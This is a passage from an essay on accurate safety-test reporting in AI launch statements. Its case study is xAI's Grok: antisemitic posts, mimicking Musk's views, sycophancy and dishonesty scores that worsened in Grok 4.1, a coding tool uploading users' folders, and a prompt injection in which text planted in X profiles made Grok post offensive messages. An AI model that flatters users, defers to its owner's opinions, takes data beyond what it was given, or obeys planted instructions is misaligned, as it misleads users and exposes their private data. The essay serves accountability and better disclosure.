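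A launch statement that "the model passed our safety tests" could therefore have been true on 8 July. It would not have meant that xAI tested the Grok update thoroughly before releasing it, and xAI has not published evidence that it did.

### The Grok 4 launch

xAI launched Grok 4 about a day after turning the bot off and two days before explaining the failure. Musk and his colleagues did not mention the antisemitic posts during the livestream, according to both VentureBeat and TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*. The closest Musk came was to say that the most important thing for AI safety was to be "maximally truth-seeking", and to compare instilling values in an AI with raising a powerful child.

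The posts had come from a bot running Grok 3. Viewers of the Grok 4 launch could not tell whether the new model would have the same fault, especially as it had no safety report. xAI may not have known the full cause yet, but it should still have said something about the posts, even briefly. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, wrote that Grok 3 had already had three incidents in which apparently unvetted changes led to an emergency rollback, and that the launch should have addressed this honestly.

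A related problem soon appeared in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found a meme about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views and tried to match them. xAI disclosed both problems in mid-July and changed the prompt. Willison could link to the changes on GitHub, so this time the prompts served as a public record. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI also said "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" for the searches for Musk's views, so xAI did not treat prompt changes as a complete remedy. It did not explain why its tests had missed a question as simple as the model's surname.

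### How officials responded

On 9 July a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdogan, Atatürk and religious values rather than for antisemitism, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Poland asked the European Commission the same day to investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting the following week, according to Kolodny's *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*. In September the Commission sent X formal questions that covered the antisemitic posts.

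The American lawmakers who wrote on 21 July asked the most useful questions about testing. The group, 14 senators and two House members from both parties, wanted to know:

- which tests xAI completes before it updates Grok, and whether any of them look for antisemitism;
- whether it had followed a different process for the May and July updates;
- which checks it had added after May;
- whether there had been warning signs before either update and, if so, why xAI had released it.

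Lim's letter was a reply to a different group, led by Representatives Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer. Suozzi thanked xAI for a thorough response and warned about biased output from AI companies generally. His praise was generous. The House members had asked, among other things, what xAI had changed when Musk announced the improvement on 4 July, and Lim does not explain this in the published parts of the letter.

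Days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million to use Grok. Jewish Democrats in the House asked whether Musk could alter the government's version, and whether the Pentagon had checked that the failure would not recur in it. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised further concerns in a letter, which her office announced in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025).

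### Grok's failures since then

Grok produced more hate speech in November 2025. *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (Foo, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson called it "appalling" and that X did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

A larger scandal began at the end of that year, after X let users edit posted images with Grok. People used it to undress women and children in photographs. Masnick and Bode (2026) recount that Musk first joined in by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later warned that people who made illegal images would "suffer consequences". His warning did not address how xAI had tested the feature.

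X then announced restrictions. The Dutch court document *ruling offlimits grok* cites a January 2026 Guardian test in which reporters could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and post the videos on X. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and a court in Amsterdam later ordered X and xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands.

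Lawsuits may reveal more than the companies have. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (Puri, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, alleging that Grok had produced such images despite promised safeguards. New Mexico sued on 1 December, alleging that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If that is true, better tests alone would not have prevented the failure, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

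In July 2026 users found that Grok Build, a programming tool, could upload whole folders from their computers to xAI's storage. One person reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way. Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI turned off default data retention and published the tool's code. Outsiders could then inspect the current version, which they couldn't do after most of Grok's other failures. But Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool had uploaded so much, and the code was published without the change history that would show how the feature came about.

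The following month, users made Grok post offensive messages by planting text in their X profiles, IBTimes UK (2026) reported. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had warned xAI of a similar weakness in 2024, when Grok's system prompt included each user's name and handle. According to Willison, xAI closed Rehberger's reports as "informational". The two flaws may not be identical, but an account of the 2026 incident should have mentioned the earlier warning.

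When some users began receiving gibberish that August, xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok's account on X called the problem a rare, temporary glitch. A chatbot's explanation of its own fault is poor evidence because the model usually has no access to the engineering records.

xAI's July 2025 statement is more detailed than any xAI response described in news coverage of these later failures, though the company may have given fuller accounts elsewhere.

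### The comparison with OpenAI

xAI was more precise about the immediate cause than OpenAI had been in its second post about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because xAI published the instructions it blamed and the time they took effect. OpenAI was much more open about its decision to launch, and admitted that it had gone ahead despite some testers' doubts. A month after its first explanation, xAI sent a letter to Congress and still did not say whether anyone had tested the update.

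## How to write a launch statement that is accurate

The person who drafts a launch announcement usually didn't run the tests, and has to summarize other people's results in a few sentences by a fixed date. Before describing the testing, it helps to write down which version was tested, which tests were run, when and by whom, what the results were, and how they affected the decision to launch. An announcement has room for only some of these facts. The drafter should include whatever customers need to avoid a false impression, and leave the rest for the safety report.

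### Two reporting standards to borrow from

Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, among others, published *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, some of them at frontier AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It is meant to get companies to describe tests they already run, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria.

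No company appears to have announced that it follows the standard. The three reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before the standard did, so their gaps are not evidence that the companies ignored it.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, drew up a broader checklist from a review of 52 papers. Several of its questions suit a launch:

- Did the company test earlier versions and not report the results?
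- Did the reported results come from a version other than the released one?
- When did the tests take place, when did the results come out, and who received them at each stage?
- If the report is not available yet, when and where will it appear?

The checklist is still a draft, and the researchers are consulting experts on it. They have built a public website that gathers existing results for 5,816 models. A company's scores can appear there without the company doing anything, so a listing does not mean the company has adopted the cards. The researchers are working with Hugging Face and talking to government institutes, but no leading AI company seems to have committed to filling in the cards.

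Their data suggest that companies rarely publish the basic settings needed to repeat a test. In 180 cases where a company and an outsider had both reported a model's score on the same test, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of these settings, and the companies' entries contained none. Some of this gap may come from the website's sources, which could miss a setting that a company published only in a PDF.

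### 1. Name the exact version tested

Most customers have never heard of checkpoints, so the announcement can say "the released version" or "a near-final version" and give the exact checkpoint name in the safety report. OpenAI's o3-mini card named both of the model's checkpoints on launch day.

xAI states in its card for Grok 4.6 that results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise noted. A default like this saves space, but it works only if the company marks every exception next to the result.

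If a company tested only earlier versions of a model, *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for an estimate of how much their capabilities differ from those of the released version. The company can give both versions' scores on the same test or briefly describe the training done after the tested version. Either is more useful than calling the change "incremental".

Internal version names can reveal to rivals how a company organises its training, so a company that wants to keep them private can use neutral labels instead. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, the July version remained in use in Codex, its coding tool, so OpenAI distinguished the two by month in the card. The month alone is not enough if a company releases two versions in the same month.

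If a launch statement is vague about which model version was tested, people tend to notice when the scores don't fit the product, as happened with o1. Even if the statement names the exact version, readers have to take it partly on trust, because Abraham and Bucknall found no company that let outsiders confirm which version was answering them.

### 2. Give the dates of testing

Companies have an understandable reason to leave out testing dates. Nine days of testing sounds short, even if 40 people worked on the tests and had prepared them months earlier. The drafter can solve this by giving the amount of work as well as the dates.

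SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, wrote its own report on GPT-5.5 with enough detail for readers to judge whether its testing was sufficient. It had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. Besides running its standard tests, it had three specialists with PhDs spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the models.

If several groups tested the model, the company should give the dates of each group's tests. It should also disclose how long it had to study the results before launch, a criterion in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Tests that finish the night before a launch count as pre-deployment tests, but they leave little time to act on a bad result.

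Staff and outside testers also know the testing dates. If the company leaves them out of its statement and a newspaper publishes them, as happened with GPT-4o, the company has to defend both the short testing period and leaving out the dates.

### 3. List the external testers and their access

If a tester doesn't want a company to use their name in its advertising, the announcement can say that the tester asked to remain anonymous. It should still describe what the tester examined and for how long.

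The drafter can often get these details from the tester. For example, SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, a standard for outside testers that it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio commits to disclosing which model configurations it had access to, the dates of access, any funding, and whether its access was too limited. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to hide unfavourable findings.

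An accurate launch statement gives the limits of a test as well as the tester's name. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 with the company's filter for biological content switched off, and did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks. An announcement could therefore cite SecureBio on what the model knew about biology, but not as evidence that the product's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Showing the sentence to the tester before publication is an easy way to catch a claim that the test doesn't support.

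Dhar and colleagues propose EvalCards, which are separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards. They want reports to name each outside evaluator and link to its assessment of the tested version. In their sample cards for two open-weight models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the section on outside assessments contains only "N.A". A company that used no outside testers should say so, because readers can't tell whether a blank means "none" or "not disclosed".

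### 4. Publish the safety report at launch, or announce that it is missing

If California's SB 53 covers a model, the company must publish the required information by launch. For other models, the company can choose when to publish. Delaying the launch until the report is ready may lose weeks of sales, and rushing the report may introduce errors. Publishing a short report with the main results at launch, and a longer one later, largely avoids both problems.

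Security is a good reason to withhold some details. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, proposes three levels of reporting to balance openness against the risk of publishing hazardous information or drawing attention to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also lets a company withhold sensitive details if an independent body vouches for them. Neither approach justifies delaying the whole report, because the company can publish everything else.

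If the report will be late, the announcement should say that it is missing and give a specific date, rather than "coming soon", and a place where it will appear. A three-week deadline that the company meets is better than a one-week deadline that it misses, since anyone can check whether the report came out on time.

### 5. Report unfavourable results beside favourable ones

The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* describes how xAI promoted that model in November 2025. Users had preferred it to the previous version in 64.78% of comparisons, and it took the top places on a test of emotional intelligence. The model card, published alongside the release, contained less welcome results:

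| Lower is better | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty on the MASK test | 43% | 49% | 46% |

xAI deserves credit for printing the older model's scores in the same table. In the text, however, it wrote only that training the model to be less sycophantic had reduced its sycophancy, and it made a similar statement about lying. Both statements may be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with a copy that had not had this training, but it published no such comparison. Most readers would conclude that the new model was better than the old one on both measures, when it was worse. The 49% was also just below the 50% limit in xAI's safety framework.

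An accurate sentence would have been no longer: "Grok 4.1 is more sycophantic than Grok 4, although our training reduced the problem."

Readers would stop reading an announcement that listed every bad score, so the drafter should pick the one most likely to change how people use the product and put it next to the related good news. For Grok 4.1 that was the sycophancy score, because a chatbot that people value for its empathy can do more harm if it also tells them what they want to hear. xAI didn't make this connection in its announcement, but The Decoder made it in a headline.

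If staff disagreed about what a result meant, the safety report should say so. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a criterion for reporting notable disagreements. OpenAI would have had a disagreement to report before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### 6. Log later changes and correct mistakes in public

The Grok 4.1 card also corrects earlier cards. In the Grok 4 card, xAI said its refusal test covered six languages, including Arabic and Russian. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that a settings error had limited the results in earlier cards to the English requests. The finding that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests therefore applied only to English.

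On the full set, the Thinking version of Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests and the other version answered 5%. xAI warned that these figures were not directly comparable with the earlier ones, so they don't show that the new model was less safe.

xAI deserves credit for admitting this, because the test is private and outsiders would have struggled to find the error. But it put the correction in the middle of a paragraph on methods and did not name the affected cards. They probably include the Grok 4 Fast card, for which xAI reused the test. xAI also did not give multilingual scores for the older models, so people who had chosen Grok 4 for Arabic or Russian still didn't know how often it refused in those languages.

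By August 2026 xAI was using a better format, with a dated changelog at the front of the Grok 4.6 card. But it did not give the old figures for the results it corrected or explain what had gone wrong, so readers need an archived copy to see how large the corrections were.

A useful log entry gives the date, the old and new figures, the reason for the change and whether it affects the company's conclusions. Silent edits are risky because other people may have saved the original page, though lawyers may also worry that critics will quote a log entry. Spelling corrections don't need an entry, but a changed score does. The company should also note the changed score in the old report, where people relying on the old score are likely to look.

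Readers also need a way to report errors. Dhar and colleagues propose a form for challenging a company's claims, a named team to answer challenges, and published deadlines for its replies.

### A launch sentence rewritten

The company, the model and all the facts in this example are invented. A company wants to announce its new model, Rowan 2, with the sentence "Our model underwent rigorous safety testing." The drafter asks the safety team what happened and learns the following:

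- The company tested a near-final checkpoint for nine days, from 9 to 17 February.
- It then trained the model further and did not repeat the tests.
- One external tester, Fennel Security, had four days to study the model's hacking ability and could not reach a conclusion.
- Role-play got past the model's safeguards in 12% of attempts, compared with 7% for Rowan 1.
- The launch is on 24 February, and the safety report will be ready three weeks later.
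- The model used too little computing power in training for SB 53 to apply.

The drafter replaces the sentence with this:

> We tested a near-final version of Rowan 2 for nine days, from 9 to 17 February. We then trained it further and have not repeated the tests on the released version. One outside tester, Fennel Security, spent four days testing its hacking ability and could not reach a conclusion. In our tests, role-play got round its safeguards 12% of the time, up from 7% for Rowan 1. Our full safety report is not ready. We will publish it here by 17 March.

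The new version is about 80 words long. It leaves out the checkpoint's name, the number of attempts and the testing methods, which belong in the report. It also drops the word "rigorous" because customers could not check that claim until March, and Fennel's experience gives them some reason to doubt it.

The marketing team will probably object that the paragraph makes Rowan 2 look worse than a rival whose maker just says "rigorous". That is a disadvantage, but the company can reduce it by changing the facts the paragraph has to report. If it spends another day or two running the automated tests on the released version, it can replace the second sentence with the results. If it gives Fennel another two weeks, it may be able to improve the third sentence too. If it postpones the launch until 17 March, it can replace the last two sentences with a link to the report.
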